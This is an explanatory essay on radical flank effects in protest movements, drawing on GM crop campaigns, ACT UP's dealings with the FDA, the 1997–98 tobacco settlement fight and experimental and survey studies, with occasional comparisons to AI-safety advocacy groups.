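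### When outside pressure changed the law: genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won much more from governments. Activist groups had been asking policymakers for stricter rules since the 1980s, when few people had heard of the technology. Between 1996 and 1999 they gained public support. In Britain, for example, opposition to the technology rose from 33% to 51%.

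Some of the protests were small and theatrical. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, a leading seed company, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. Several European countries banned crops that the EU had approved. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, campaigners got all the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their products.

In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to stop EU approvals for several years. The EU also tightened its labelling rules. By 2018 farmers were growing GM crops on only about 0.1 million hectares in Europe, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

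The campaigners had several advantages. GM food was at best slightly cheaper, so supermarkets lost little by dropping it. Green parties held office in several countries, and a few governments could block an EU decision without convincing the rest. Once national rules differed, companies had a reason to accept stricter rules that applied everywhere.

The protesters were also lucky. GM crops reached Europe in March 1996, just as the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. The disease gave people a reason to distrust official assurances about food, even though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Without that scare, the same protests might have achieved much less.

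Many scientists think the policy the campaigners won was a mistake. The agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies in 2014 and found that adopting GM crops had reduced pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22% on average. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that European attitudes also discouraged African governments from approving GM crops that could have helped poor farmers.

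The most serious accusation concerns golden rice, which scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, a cause of blindness and death in children. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to stop opposing it. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman had estimated in 2014 that delays in approving the rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over the previous decade.

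That estimate assumes that farmers could have been growing golden rice all along. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute this, pointing out that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as well as ordinary rice. Their objection reduces the campaigners' responsibility for the delay, but it doesn't apply to the GM maize and soybeans that American farmers were already growing in the 1990s.

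## How did confrontation and negotiation combine in AIDS and tobacco campaigns?

The European campaigners against GM crops mostly worked from outside government and left allies inside it to change the rules. American campaigners against AIDS and smoking also negotiated with the institutions they were fighting. For a few years, the same people in the AIDS movement both protested and negotiated, while in the tobacco movement one group negotiated a deal and another fought it.

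### Learning the science

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in early 1987. Its members wanted faster access to experimental drugs, and their main target was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) tells this story partly through interviews with the activists and scientists involved.

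On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay on the ground with mock tombstones, one reading "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested about 200 people. Before the protest, ACT UP had given its members a 35-page handbook on how the FDA approves drugs. The protesters wanted patients to get drugs that had passed the first round of safety trials, and researchers to stop giving some participants placebos in double-blind trials.

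Two weeks later, a small group of activists met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP, told Epstein that the protest "was theater and we knew it was theater". For the meeting, the group chose about five issues instead of presenting forty demands.

Few of the negotiators had scientific training. Mark Harrington, who became a leader of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee, had studied German critical theory and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense. She had a Mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, but researchers took her seriously, if reluctantly, once she could discuss their work.

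### Why officials listened

Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral drug division, feared that too few patients would join trials if they could get experimental AIDS drugs elsewhere. Martin Delaney, an activist at Project Inform, a San Francisco group that advised patients on treatments, made an argument that mattered to scientists when he replied in 1988 that restricting access was already ruining the trials. Desperate patients lied to get in, shared their pills in case some were placebos, secretly took other drugs and dropped out when they learned they were on the placebo.

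An invented example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose that 20% of untreated patients get worse within a year, but only 10% of those taking a new drug do. If 30% of the placebo group secretly take the drug and 30% of the drug group stop taking it, the results will be:

Placebo group: 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 10% = 17%

Drug group: 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 20% = 13%

Because the difference has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, researchers would need about six times as many patients to detect it reliably. Delaney argued that people with another way to get the drug would join a trial only if they were willing to follow its rules.

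Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, came to agree with much of the activists' criticism, which he called "absolutely valid" in *The Washington Post* in 1989. In June of that year he publicly backed "parallel track", a plan that Jim Eigo and other New York activists had developed. Patients who could not join a drug trial would receive the drug free while the trial went on. Larry Kramer, a founder of ACT UP, had called Fauci "an incompetent idiot", but the two met privately at that month's international AIDS conference in Montreal to discuss the plan.

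Patients and their doctors had also shown that they could do research. In 1987 activists asked Fauci to recommend pentamidine, a drug that helped prevent a deadly pneumonia. He refused because there was not enough evidence that it worked. Community groups in New York and San Francisco then ran their own trials while the government's was still delayed. In 1989 the FDA approved the inhaled form of the drug using their data, the first time it had approved a drug solely on community-based research.

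Peter Staley, another ACT UP member, later recalled in POZ, a magazine about HIV, that the group's research agenda had "wowed" scientists in Montreal. Staley was not neutral, but Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the government's AIDS trials, remembered it similarly. She was almost afraid to approach the activists for a copy. She disagreed with much of what she read, but some of it was so sensible that she was surprised her colleagues weren't already doing it. She showed it to other government statisticians, then invited activists to join their meetings. Some of the statisticians had been making similar criticisms of the trials for years.

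Officials also gave way for reasons other than protest and expertise. Conservatives at *The Wall Street Journal* and the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, had long wanted a weaker FDA, so the agency was under pressure from both sides. Patients were also importing unapproved drugs through "buyers clubs", regardless of the rules. In July 1988, three months before the big protest, FDA commissioner Frank Young announced that people could import small amounts for their own use.

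The activists took care to preserve their relationship with Fauci. In May 1990, a thousand of them demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government medical research agency where he worked, and police arrested 82. According to Harrington, Staley had suggested warning Fauci over dinner beforehand. Fauci later gave patients and activists 22 seats on the committees that planned AIDS trials, over the objections of many researchers. In return, he wanted them to tone down their rhetoric, according to a history that Epstein cites.

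### What the split cost

By the time activists got these seats, they were already dividing over who had access to officials and what to ask for. In New York, women in ACT UP were trying to change the official definition of AIDS, which left out illnesses that only women got, so some women with AIDS could not claim disability benefits. The women held a sit-in at an official's office just to get a meeting. After a government conference on women and HIV in December 1990, three of them ran into members of the Treatment and Data Committee on their way to a social event with the same officials.

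Members of the women's committee proposed a six-month halt to face-to-face meetings with the government. Harrington was astonished that anyone would want to give up the seats just after winning them. Barr was also tired of running "a participatory democracy with nine hundred people in the room". In January 1992 about a dozen people left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). TAG's *Annals of Crisis* attributes their departure to infighting that was distracting them from research and treatment.

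Treatment Action Group (TAG) continued to use confrontation as its members became more expert. The group's *TAG at Ten* records that within a week of the split, eight members chained themselves to trucks outside a drug company in Massachusetts to protest against the price of a drug. Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves read every AIDS grant the NIH had made and wrote a plan for reorganising its research. Senator Ted Kennedy based an amendment on their report, and the reform became law in 1993.

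Expertise therefore helped one movement do both jobs, and TAG continued to do them after the split, but expertise also helped cause the split. Those who mastered the science tended to be well-educated white men, as were most ACT UP members, and they had less and less in common with people who still needed a committee's jargon explained. Similar splits happened in San Francisco, Chicago and Portland. In San Francisco, members openly disagreed about making decisions by consensus, but the underlying dispute was whether to concentrate on drugs or also fight racism, sexism and unequal health care. That dispute might have divided them even if none of them had learned the science.

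Epstein writes that knowledge still reached other activists through newsletters, but the movement lost some of its ability to hold its expert negotiators to account. People who wanted research on alternative treatments now had to persuade the leading activists before they could reach officials. Jason Heyman, who tried to raise the subject at a meeting, called these activists "a wall" between his side and the establishment.

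Some groups also took money from funders with a stake in their advice. In 1992 Project Inform, which recommended early treatment with AZT, accepted $150,000 from the drug's manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome. TAG took a small donation and arranged for the company to give $1 million to community research. AZT's opponents attacked the groups for this. Staley said he would take money from the devil if he had to do so to save his life and his friends' lives.

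Activists who learned the science were still sometimes wrong. Project Inform and the American authorities both supported giving AZT to infected people who had no symptoms yet, but in 1993 the European Concorde trial reported that starting early did not help them live longer. TAG and ACT UP later quarrelled in public over whether trials should be faster or more thorough. According to POZ, they made peace and signed a joint petition for early access to a new drug.

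Faster drug approval has had effects the early activists did not want. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a veteran of the early campaigns defends them but accuses some current patient groups of trying to dismantle the FDA, sometimes colluding with drug companies.

### Matthew Myers joins the tobacco talks

Tobacco campaigners had reasons to distrust deals. In 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets but also stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. In 1970 it banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio, which meant broadcasters no longer had to run free anti-smoking messages in reply. Those messages had been hurting the companies more than their own advertisements had helped them. In *Smoke in Their Eyes*, Michael Pertschuk describes the industry's strategy as "give an inch to gain a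 decade". He had fought the companies for more than 35 years, including as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency.

The companies became more vulnerable in 1994, when Mississippi sued them for what it had spent treating sick smokers. By the end of 1997, 41 states had sued. Meanwhile, the FDA, under Commissioner David Kessler, had claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. In April 1996 the historian Richard Kluger proposed that Congress protect the companies from lawsuits if they accepted FDA regulation. The idea intrigued Pertschuk, although he found immunity galling. In thirty years of lawsuits, the companies had never paid a cent to a victim, and nobody knew whether the states' new legal theories would work.

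In the spring of 1997, tobacco companies began secret talks with several state attorneys general. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids joined as an adviser. The White House had wanted someone there to speak for public health. In Frontline's *Matthew Myers*, an interview from early 1998, he called the company executives "the greatest mass murderers in the history of mankind", but said he had tried to set aside his feelings and ask what would reduce smoking.

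Myers said he had told the companies he "wasn't there on anybody's behalf". After the first meeting, he and his colleagues arranged a call with the heads of several large health charities and the American Medical Association, who hoped he would keep going while they decided whether to send others. Local campaigners found out when the talks became public less than two weeks later. Many thought nobody could represent the whole movement, and most thought it was wrong for any health group to negotiate secretly with the industry.

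### The case for and against the deal

The negotiators announced their proposal on 20 June 1997. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept FDA regulation and restrict their advertising. In exchange, Congress would end class actions, in which many victims sue together, and limit other lawsuits.

Myers later said that he had neither signed nor endorsed the agreement, though on the day he called it the "most fundamental change in the history of tobacco control". His side argued that the companies had lost only one case in nearly forty years, and that even winning in court could not produce some of the changes the agreement offered. Bargaining was also necessary for some of the terms because, according to a U.S. Senate report, they would restrict the companies' constitutional rights and Congress could not impose them without the companies' consent.

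Stanton Glantz, a scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, led the most outspoken opponents of the deal. In Frontline's *Dr. Stanton Glantz*, he said the tobacco industry had more power in the United States Congress than anywhere else. He wanted to keep fighting in cities and state courts, where campaigners had been winning. He also called the deal "five cents on the dollar", because smoking cost the country $100 billion to $110 billion a year and the companies would pay about $12 billion, which they could deduct from their taxes. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, those figures come to about seven cents, which is still a small share of the cost.

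Kessler and the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop also opposed the deal, but they had more faith in Washington and wanted Congress to pass something stronger. Neither fits the usual picture of a radical flank, because both had run federal health agencies and members of Congress from both parties had asked them to lead an advisory committee on tobacco. The committee concluded in July 1997 that the deal fell far short of a sound policy. Because Koop and Kessler were so respected, most health organisations toned down their support for the deal.

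Some opponents made personal attacks. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), a review of Pertschuk's book by a reporter who had covered the negotiations, describes picketers handing out posters of Myers and a colleague "wanted for selling out the public's health". The picketers accused his organisation of hoping to make millions from the settlement. Under a clause Myers had written, an independent body would distribute $500 million a year for anti-smoking campaigns to groups with relevant experience. He promised that his group would not take any of the money, but the accusation persisted.

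By the autumn of 1997 the movement had two rival coalitions. ENACT, which Myers's organisation set up, included the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association. Its priority was a comprehensive law, and it was willing to consider some legal protection for the companies. Save Lives, Not Tobacco rejected any such protection. It had little money but more than 350 member groups, many of them local. Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) describe the two coalitions from the opponents' side. Michele Bloch helped run communications for one coalition, and Richard Daynard had represented people suing the industry.

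Koop refused to be a spokesman for ENACT because he thought it was "being too meek", according to California Healthline's *Koop Won’t Lead Anti-Tobacco Campaign*. In February 1998, he and Kessler held a press conference to show that health groups were united against legal protection. Five ENACT members surprised them by announcing in a letter that they could accept limited protection.

### The McCain bill

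Senator John McCain, a Republican, turned the deal into a bill that was tougher on the companies. They would pay $516 billion over 25 years, 40% more than in the original deal, and face roughly twice the penalties if youth smoking did not fall far enough. Instead of immunity from class actions, they would get only a $6.5 billion annual cap on damages payments. McCain's committee approved the bill 19 to 1.

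The opponents had therefore helped produce a tougher bill, but the companies had not agreed to it. They withdrew their support and spent $40 million on advertisements that presented the bill as a tax increase. Health groups could afford almost no advertising in reply.

Koop and Save Lives also wanted to remove the limit on damages, but President Clinton feared this would defeat the bill. Senators voted to keep alive an amendment removing the limit. Some who supported it wanted to hold the companies to account, while others hoped the change would kill the bill. Republicans also redirected some of the money to a tax cut for married couples. In June 1998, supporters failed to get the 60 votes needed to end debate, and Republican leaders dropped the bill.

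Koop called this "public health malpractice". Save Lives condemned it in public, but Bloch and colleagues admit that some of its members were privately relieved.

### What did the refusal gain and lose?

The states continued with their lawsuits. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had settled separately for a total of $36 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, worth $206 billion over 26 years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco. Congress gave the agency that authority in June 2009.

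| | Payments | FDA authority over tobacco | Legal protection for the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed deal, June 1997 | $368.5 billion over 25 years | Yes | No class actions; limits on other lawsuits |
| McCain bill, 1998 | $516 billion over 25 years | Yes | Yearly limit on damages, which senators voted against protecting |
| State settlements, 1997–98 | About $242 billion | No | Only an end to the states' own claims |
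| Law of 2009 | Fees to pay for regulation | Yes, but no power to ban cigarettes or remove all nicotine | None |

Pertschuk thinks the movement's leaders "blew the opportunity of a lifetime". According to Publishers Weekly, he blames the industry for much of the bill's failure but attributes the "killing blows" to those leaders. The states received about two-thirds of what the companies had offered in 1997, though some of that offer would have gone to national programmes. Washington Monthly complains that the states spent most of their money on potholes and budget shortfalls, and calls the reforms that came with the money relatively weak.

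The greatest loss may have been the twelve years without FDA regulation. Bloch and colleagues put American deaths from tobacco at 440,000 a year. If earlier regulation had eventually prevented 1% of these, it would have saved 4,400 lives a year. The companies' consent might also have been valuable. In 2012, after several companies sued, a federal appeals court struck down the FDA's first graphic warnings for cigarette packets on free speech grounds.

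Opponents of the 1997 deal can point to court results. Minnesota's case forced the companies to make millions of internal documents public, and the case might have ended early if Congress had passed the deal that summer, as the negotiators had urged. In 2006, a federal judge found that the companies had violated racketeering law, in a lawsuit the Clinton administration had filed in 1999. Glantz had also argued that the states could get a good settlement without offering immunity, and Mississippi did so within two weeks of the deal, settling for $3.3 billion.

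Pertschuk's argument also depends on Congress being willing to pass a deal that the movement supported, and it might not have been. The Republicans who controlled Congress disliked the FDA and tax increases, and the original deal never came to a vote. Bloch and colleagues think the bill's defeat may have been inevitable, though they agree the movement's divisions made things worse. The movement probably did lose a chance of early regulation by refusing, but nobody can say how good that chance was.

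The same dispute continued over the 2009 law. Viscusi and Hersch trace the law to the attempt to pass the settlement through Congress. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, describe it as a bargain between health groups and Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company. The three welcomed its bigger warnings and the new freedom it gave states to regulate advertising, but objected that it gave the industry three non-voting seats on a scientific advisory committee and stopped states from setting their own product standards. They also thought that health groups had settled for terms negotiated years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and could have got more after the 2008 election. But Philip Morris had accepted regulation without getting the protection from lawsuits that it and the other companies wanted in 1997.

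### Why the AIDS activists found it easier to do both

ACT UP had an advantage because it was arguing about questions that trials or experts could answer. A trial could show whether a drug prevented pneumonia, and a statistician could say whether a study would still work under different rules, so officials could change their minds without trusting the activists. The tobacco campaigners Myers and Glantz agreed that cigarettes killed people and that the companies had lied about it. But they disagreed about what juries and Congress would do, and in 1997 neither could prove the other wrong.

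The AIDS negotiators also began with more trust from their own side. Barr and Harrington belonged to ACT UP, whose demands they took to officials, and its members had read the same handbook. Myers dealt mainly with the heads of national organisations. One activist told Pertschuk that when Myers's centre was silent, Glantz "filled the void". Telling people earlier might have reduced their suspicion, but it would not have won over Glantz, who did not want any deal that went through Congress. ACT UP's members also stopped trusting their negotiators once some members had regular access to officials and others did not.

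The biggest difference was what the other side wanted. Fauci, like the activists, was trying to find treatments for AIDS. If parallel track made patients more willing to follow trial rules, he benefited even if ACT UP picketed his office the next day. The tobacco companies were paying for an end to most lawsuits, and, as in the earlier bargaining example, a deal that left the threat of those lawsuits in place was worth much less to them. Myers could not promise to remove that threat because only Congress could do so, and Koop, Glantz and the groups in Save Lives were free to lobby Congress against removing it.

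## What do experiments, surveys and cross-country data show?

Psychologists and sociologists use small experiments to test how radicals affect other groups in a movement, because nobody can rerun the civil rights movement or the tobacco talks without the radicals. They invent two protest groups, describe the first as radical to some participants and as moderate to others, and ask everyone what they think of the second. Other researchers have surveyed people before and after a real blockade, tracked what newspapers and their readers wrote, or compared campaigns in many countries. Most of this work measures public opinion. Hardly anyone has measured the trust of officials, which policy organisations also need.

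### Tactics or aims?

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, 1,116 people read one of four descriptions of an animal rights group. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations, and rated that group.

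The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil-fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The second group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and trained local people, so it was fairly close to a policy-facing organisation, though it also demonstrated.

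| Rating of the second group | When the first group used moderate tactics | When the first group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the group, climate | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| How radical its tactics seemed, climate | 19.1 | 14.9 |

Participants saw the second group as less radical, and identified with it more, when it appeared next to a radical group. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

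The gains were small. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. For support in the climate experiment, this gives:

d = (73.2 − 69.3) / 27.8 ≈ 0.14

The animal rights experiment gives the same figure. With an effect of this size, if we randomly picked one person who had read about radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would favour the moderates more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if tactics made no difference.

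Radical aims had almost no effect on support for the second group, changing it by about half a point out of 100 in the climate experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people outside a movement trust what a group does more than what it says it wants. If so, an organisation like ControlAI, which seeks a ban through conventional lobbying, won't make milder groups look more reasonable to the public, but it may still lose support itself. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims cut support for the group that held them from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99.

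The radical and moderate aims differed less than the radical and moderate tactics did, though. Participants rated the radical climate tactics about 46 points more radical than the moderate ones, but the radical aim only 26 points more radical than the moderate one. If each point of difference had the same effect for aims as for tactics, the radical aim would have raised support for the second group by about 2.2 points (3.8 × 26/46), an effect the experiment was too small to rule out.

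Stop AI combines radical aims with radical tactics. In both experiments, radical tactics helped the second group less when the first group's aims were radical too. In the climate experiment, the gain was 2.6 points instead of 5.1. The differences in both experiments could be due to chance.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their method favours contrast, because participants read about one group soon after the other. With a longer gap, people might have carried a bad impression of the first group over to the second. Nobody in the experiments tried to link the two groups, whereas a politician who opposes AI regulation would have good reason to. Every participant read about two groups, so the results don't show whether moderates are better off with a radical group alongside them than without one.

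### Repeating the experiment

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) tested whether contrast also changes how people see the radicals. They showed 485 people in Britain an invented news article about students protesting against a university's decision to serve less green food at its events. One group, PlanetVeg, demonstrated peacefully and emailed staff and students. A second group, SuperGreens, was also peaceful in some versions, but in others its members harassed people who would not sign their petition, and a security guard was injured at their demonstration.

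Participants said whether they would join PlanetVeg's protests, give it money or otherwise support it. Their average support was 3.36 out of 7 when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when SuperGreens was violent, an effect size of 0.50, more than three times as large as in the earlier experiments. SuperGreens did not lose significantly more support beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one.

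The results were almost the reverse when 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking. Support for the peaceful group was 3.56 when the other group was also peaceful and 3.83 when it was violent, a difference that could easily be chance. But support for the violent group was lower when the other group was peaceful (1.91) than when it was also violent (2.70).

Dasch and colleagues suggest that the difference arose partly because the fracking article said the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, which may have made it harder for the moderates to benefit. PauseAI and Stop AI have a similar history, since two of Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI.

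The audience may also have mattered. Almost everyone in the British experiment already sympathised with environmentalism. In the American one, strong sympathisers favoured the moderates more when the other group was violent and people who resisted the cause did not, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the main part of the British experiment with 127 Americans and found practically no effect (d = 0.03). The sample was less conservative than the British one and had a smaller share of women, and by chance one version of the article went to noticeably more graduates than the other. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. That range excludes the 0.50 from Britain but includes the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. A study would need about 1,600 people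 to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a French experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people. The researchers told each of four groups about a different protest: a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. They compared these groups with a control group. If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 1,600 members, enough to detect an effect smaller than 0.14. The researchers found no evidence that extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group.

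They did find that extreme protests reduced support for the protesters, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies. More extreme protests caused larger drops. A moderate group campaigning for that tax would have faced a less receptive public, whatever people thought of the group itself.

### Before and after a motorway blockade

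Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposes new fossil-fuel projects, blockaded the motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022. For *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*, Ozden and Ostarek (2023) surveyed 1,741 people through the polling company YouGov on 4 November. They contacted the same people again from 14 November, and 1,415 replied.

In the survey reported in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026). The fund supports climate protest, so it has an interest in reporting that protest helps, but these are the published figures.

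The same people answered both surveys, so the rise can't come from picking greener people the second time. But the whole country could hear about the blockade, so there was no unexposed group to compare them with. The United Nations climate summit in Egypt also opened on 6 November and was still under way when the second survey began.

Ostarek and colleagues linked the increase to people's awareness of Just Stop Oil. But awareness isn't random, because people who follow the news hear more about blockades and about everything else. Suppose half the population follows the news, and the summit raises their support for Friends of the Earth from 54% to 60%. The other half hears about neither the summit nor the blockade, and its support stays at 46%. Overall support then rises from 50% to 53%, and all the increase is among people who know about Just Stop Oil, even though the blockade had no effect.

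Social Change Lab, which considers the paper its own work, was less cautious in Big Issue, writing that awareness of a protest "made people more likely to support Friends of the Earth". The survey is consistent with that claim but can't prove it. It does suggest that a large, immediate loss of support for Friends of the Earth is unlikely, which is useful for moderate groups to know when a blockade is in the news.

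### What German newspapers and their readers wrote

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) followed two real groups for much longer. Fridays for Future mostly held authorised demonstrations, while Last Generation blocked traffic and vandalised property. The researchers collected 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from four left-leaning and four right-leaning German news outlets. They used a language model to rate how favourable each article and comment was to Fridays for Future, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of human readers.

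Mayrhofer and colleagues used coverage of Fridays for Future as a baseline, because opinions of the group could have changed for many reasons. They counted a positive radical flank effect only when coverage of Last Generation predicted more favourable views of Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future did.

By this measure, an increase in coverage of Last Generation within a 30-day window had a positive effect on articles in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. In reader comments, support for Fridays for Future rose on left-leaning sites and fell on right-leaning ones.

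None of the gains lasted. As articles about Last Generation accumulated over the years, they had no clear effect on how outlets portrayed Fridays for Future. Commenters on left-leaning sites became more favourable to Fridays for Future, but less than expected from the baseline, so the long-term effect on those commenters was negative.

People who comment on news sites are not typical voters. On right-leaning sites, 88% of comments were unfavourable to Fridays for Future, although 65% of the articles were favourable. Months with many blockades may also have differed from other months in ways the baseline did not account for. Still, the comments show how news readers reacted to real groups over several years, which the experiments can't show.

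The split between left and right may be partly due to how the press described the protests. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarises research finding that German media of all kinds wrote about Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and criminality. Right-leaning, populist and tabloid outlets did this more often, and right-wing populist ones tended to treat all climate protest as criminal. Their readers therefore had less reason to see Fridays for Future as the respectable alternative. In the American experiments, where party made no difference, all participants read the same neutral description.

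### Do people turn against the cause?

Moderate groups can become more popular while support for the policy they want falls. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics did not reduce support for climate policies, but the French researchers found that they did. In three earlier experiments, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, reading about extreme tactics in animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests also reduced participants' support for the cause.

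Other researchers have found that people dislike the protesters without turning against their cause. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) reported that people disapproved of obstructive climate protests, but the protests had no significant effect on support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray-painting.

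In both experiments, participants thought the blockaders were more immoral and supported them less. In the British experiment, which asked more detailed questions, the blockade also left people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it than the rally did. Nylund suggested that climate change may be so widely recognised as urgent that people keep supporting action even when they dislike the protesters. AI risk has had much less time to gain that recognition, so people who support action on it may be easier to put off.

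Nylund and colleagues had also expected people to be more forgiving when protesters targeted a fossil-fuel company's headquarters instead of a shopping centre or department store, but the target made no difference. The public may therefore be little more forgiving of Stop AI for blocking OpenAI's door than for blocking a road.

Most of these experiments used invented protests. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt describes preliminary results from a randomised trial that used real news. The researchers found every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years and selected 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They then compared 2,573 people who had each just read one of the articles with 649 who had not.

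Support for three environmental policies was 3% higher among the readers, from a baseline of 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5% lower, from a baseline of 54%. Readers were also more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems. The effects may fade quickly or build up over many articles, and the trial can't show which. When the researchers asked twelve colleagues which result mattered more, six leaned towards policy support, one leaned towards identity, and five thought it was too uncertain to say.

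Arrests do not necessarily increase public support either. In a study of 1,132 Germans, hearing about the government's strict response to Last Generation did not increase support for the group, although Sprengholz and Meier (2025) had expected it to. They thought widespread resentment of the group might explain this. Repression may backfire, increasing sympathy for protesters, only if people did not already resent them.

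### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. They measured whether each campaign succeeded, which is better evidence about power than the results of an opinion survey. Of the 48 campaigns that had an armed group alongside them, 22 succeeded (46%), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60%).

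If armed groups made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The gap was somewhat wider when the armed group came from within the campaign, but this wider gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. The average effect could also be near zero because armed groups helped some campaigns and hurt others.

Campaigns with armed groups alongside them had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with 100,000 for those without, after adjusting for population. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, so armed groups may harm a campaign's chances by frightening people away. But Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that activists may instead have taken up arms because too few people had joined them.

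To deal with this problem, they looked closely at four campaigns in which the armed group appeared either before the peaceful campaign or when participation was at its peak. In South Africa, armed opponents of apartheid came from within the movement in both the 1952–61 campaign, which failed, and the 1983–94 campaign, which succeeded, so having an armed wing did not determine the outcome.

They also cite the sociologist William Gamson, who studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. He found that moderate groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant organisations pursued the same interests. His cases resemble AI advocacy more than a revolution does, but they all predate television.

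### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers compared | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | An invented neighbour with radical or moderate tactics | Small gain in both experiments |
| Dasch and colleagues | An invented neighbour that was violent or peaceful | Gain in Britain; no clear change in the US |
| Kane | The same as in Britain, with Americans | No clear change |
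| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Extreme protests with a control group, in France | No gain |
| Ostarek and colleagues | The same Britons before and after a real blockade | Up 3.3 percentage points |
| Mayrhofer and colleagues | More or less news coverage of a real radical group | Brief gain among left-leaning commenters, brief loss among right-leaning ones |

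Chance probably explains some of the disagreement. If the true effect is as small as about 0.14, experiments with a few hundred people will often miss it, and those that find an effect will tend to overestimate it. Journals also prefer to publish clear results. The Hamburg summary describes a 2025 research review by Chamberlain and Madsen in which moderates usually gained or lost and seldom stayed the same, perhaps partly because researchers who found no change were less likely to publish.

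The studies also differ in what they compared protests with. When some participants read about a march and others read about a blockade, both protests get the same attention. Outside the laboratory, newspapers often ignore marches, so this design removes a blockade's main advantage. The British trial with real articles compared reading about a protest with not reading about one, which may be why it found a clear rise in salience.

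Timing may also explain why reactions to the protesters themselves look worse in experiments than in field studies. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that experiments capture people's first reaction to an unfamiliar group, which may be mostly annoyance, while field studies include people who have got used to the protests. This doesn't explain the French result for moderates, since first impressions of two groups side by side should favour contrast.

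Climate Emergency Fund argues for caution about experiments that find a backlash, because reading one description of a protest is very different from living through a campaign. That is reasonable, but the same objection applies to the experiments in which moderates gained.

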